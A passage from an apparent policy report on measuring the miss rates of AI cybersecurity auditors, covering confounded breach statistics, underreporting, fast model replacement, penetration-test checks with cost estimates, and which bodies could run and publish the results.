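| Large clients with a breach | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Small clients with a breach | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| All clients with a breach | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Auditor A looks worse overall, although its rate is lower for both large and small clients. An insurer can correct for this by calculating both auditors' rates for the same mix of large and small clients. If half of each auditor's clients were large, the rates would be 1.75% for A and 2.5% for B. The insurer can do the same for industries, but each further division leaves fewer companies in each group.

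The insurer can't adjust for things it hasn't measured, such as how careful a company's managers are, so the selection effect remains. A strict auditor may drive careless companies to its rivals, and its remaining clients would then have fewer breaches even if its audits led to no repairs.

#### Unreported breaches

Not every breach leads to a claim. If only half did, breach rates of 2% and 3% would produce claim rates of 1% and 1.5%, and the insurer would need about 7,700 companies per auditor instead of 3,800.

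The bigger danger is that breach reporting differs between auditors. Suppose a strict auditor insists on good logs, so its clients notice 80% of their breaches, while a lenient auditor's clients notice 40%. If the true breach rates are 2% and 3%, the recorded rates will be 1.6% and 1.2%, and the strict auditor will look worse even though its clients have fewer breaches.

#### Models that change before the data arrive

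Vendors may replace an AI auditor's model before its breach record is complete. Suppose a vendor does so every six months. An insurer has to follow each company that the first model audits between January and June for a year, and may need six more months to collect the claims. The results would arrive in December of the following year, when the vendor was already using its fourth model. If the insurer combined the records of all four, good results from some models could conceal bad results from another.

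A single breach can reveal an auditor's mistake much sooner. An investigator can find out how the attacker got in and then check the saved audit evidence for that weakness. If the weakness was there on the day of the audit and the audit covered that system, the auditor missed it. The vendor can then search its other clients' evidence for the same mistake, which an AI auditor may have repeated thousands of times.

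### Combining the checks

Penetration tests can show whether cheaper checks work. If testers find a false pass, the scheme's organiser can look up who signed the report, whether an inspector approved the file and whether a second auditor agreed. After a few dozen cases, the organiser would know which of those checks tend to fail and for which kinds of flaw.

Suppose three AI auditors together examine 10,000 companies a year. A person reviews and signs every report, and the organiser plants wrong conclusions in some of them to see how many the reviewers catch. Inspectors read a random selection of files. A second auditor, built on a different model, repeats 1,000 of the audits at $500 each. Testers attack 60 of the companies each auditor passed, at $15,000 per company. The repeat audits would cost $500,000 and the attacks $2.7 million, for a total of $3.2 million, or $320 per company audited.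 That is about 2% of the price of a $15,000 audit but 64% of the price of a $500 one, so vendors of cheap AI audits would probably resist paying for it.

#### Who could run and publish it

Audit firms and AI vendors shouldn't run the scheme, since they would be publishing their own failures. Insurers lose money when an insecure company passes, so they have a reason to find out which auditors are good. But each insurer sees only its own customers' claims and may not want to share what it learns with competitors.

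A framework's owner has the most power over auditors, because it can refuse to accept their reports. The PCI council already tests scanning vendors and could require tests of AI auditors too. IASME could do the same for Cyber Essentials, and the free insurance that comes with the certificate already produces claims data. But an organisation that promotes a certificate may not want to publish how many certificate holders are insecure.

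The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, which the AICPA expects to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If it covers AI auditors, customers won't be able to interpret a pass unless they know whether anyone measured the auditors' miss rates.

The FRC (2026) publishes figures on audit firms but stresses that they are not a league table, and the Center for Audit Quality warns against using the PCAOB's inspection reports to rank firms. That caution makes sense when inspectors choose a few audits per firm, mostly by risk. Larger random samples would support at least rough comparisons.

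The framework's owner could make the tests compulsory, and an independent body could choose the companies and hire the testers. A flat charge on every audit could pay for this, like the central pool in Gujarat, so that nobody's income depended on the results. Insurers would supply claims data without naming their customers. The independent body would publish the results for each version of each AI auditor with margins of error, so that a hospital wouldn't choose one auditor over another just because testers broke into three of the first auditor's clients and five of the second's.
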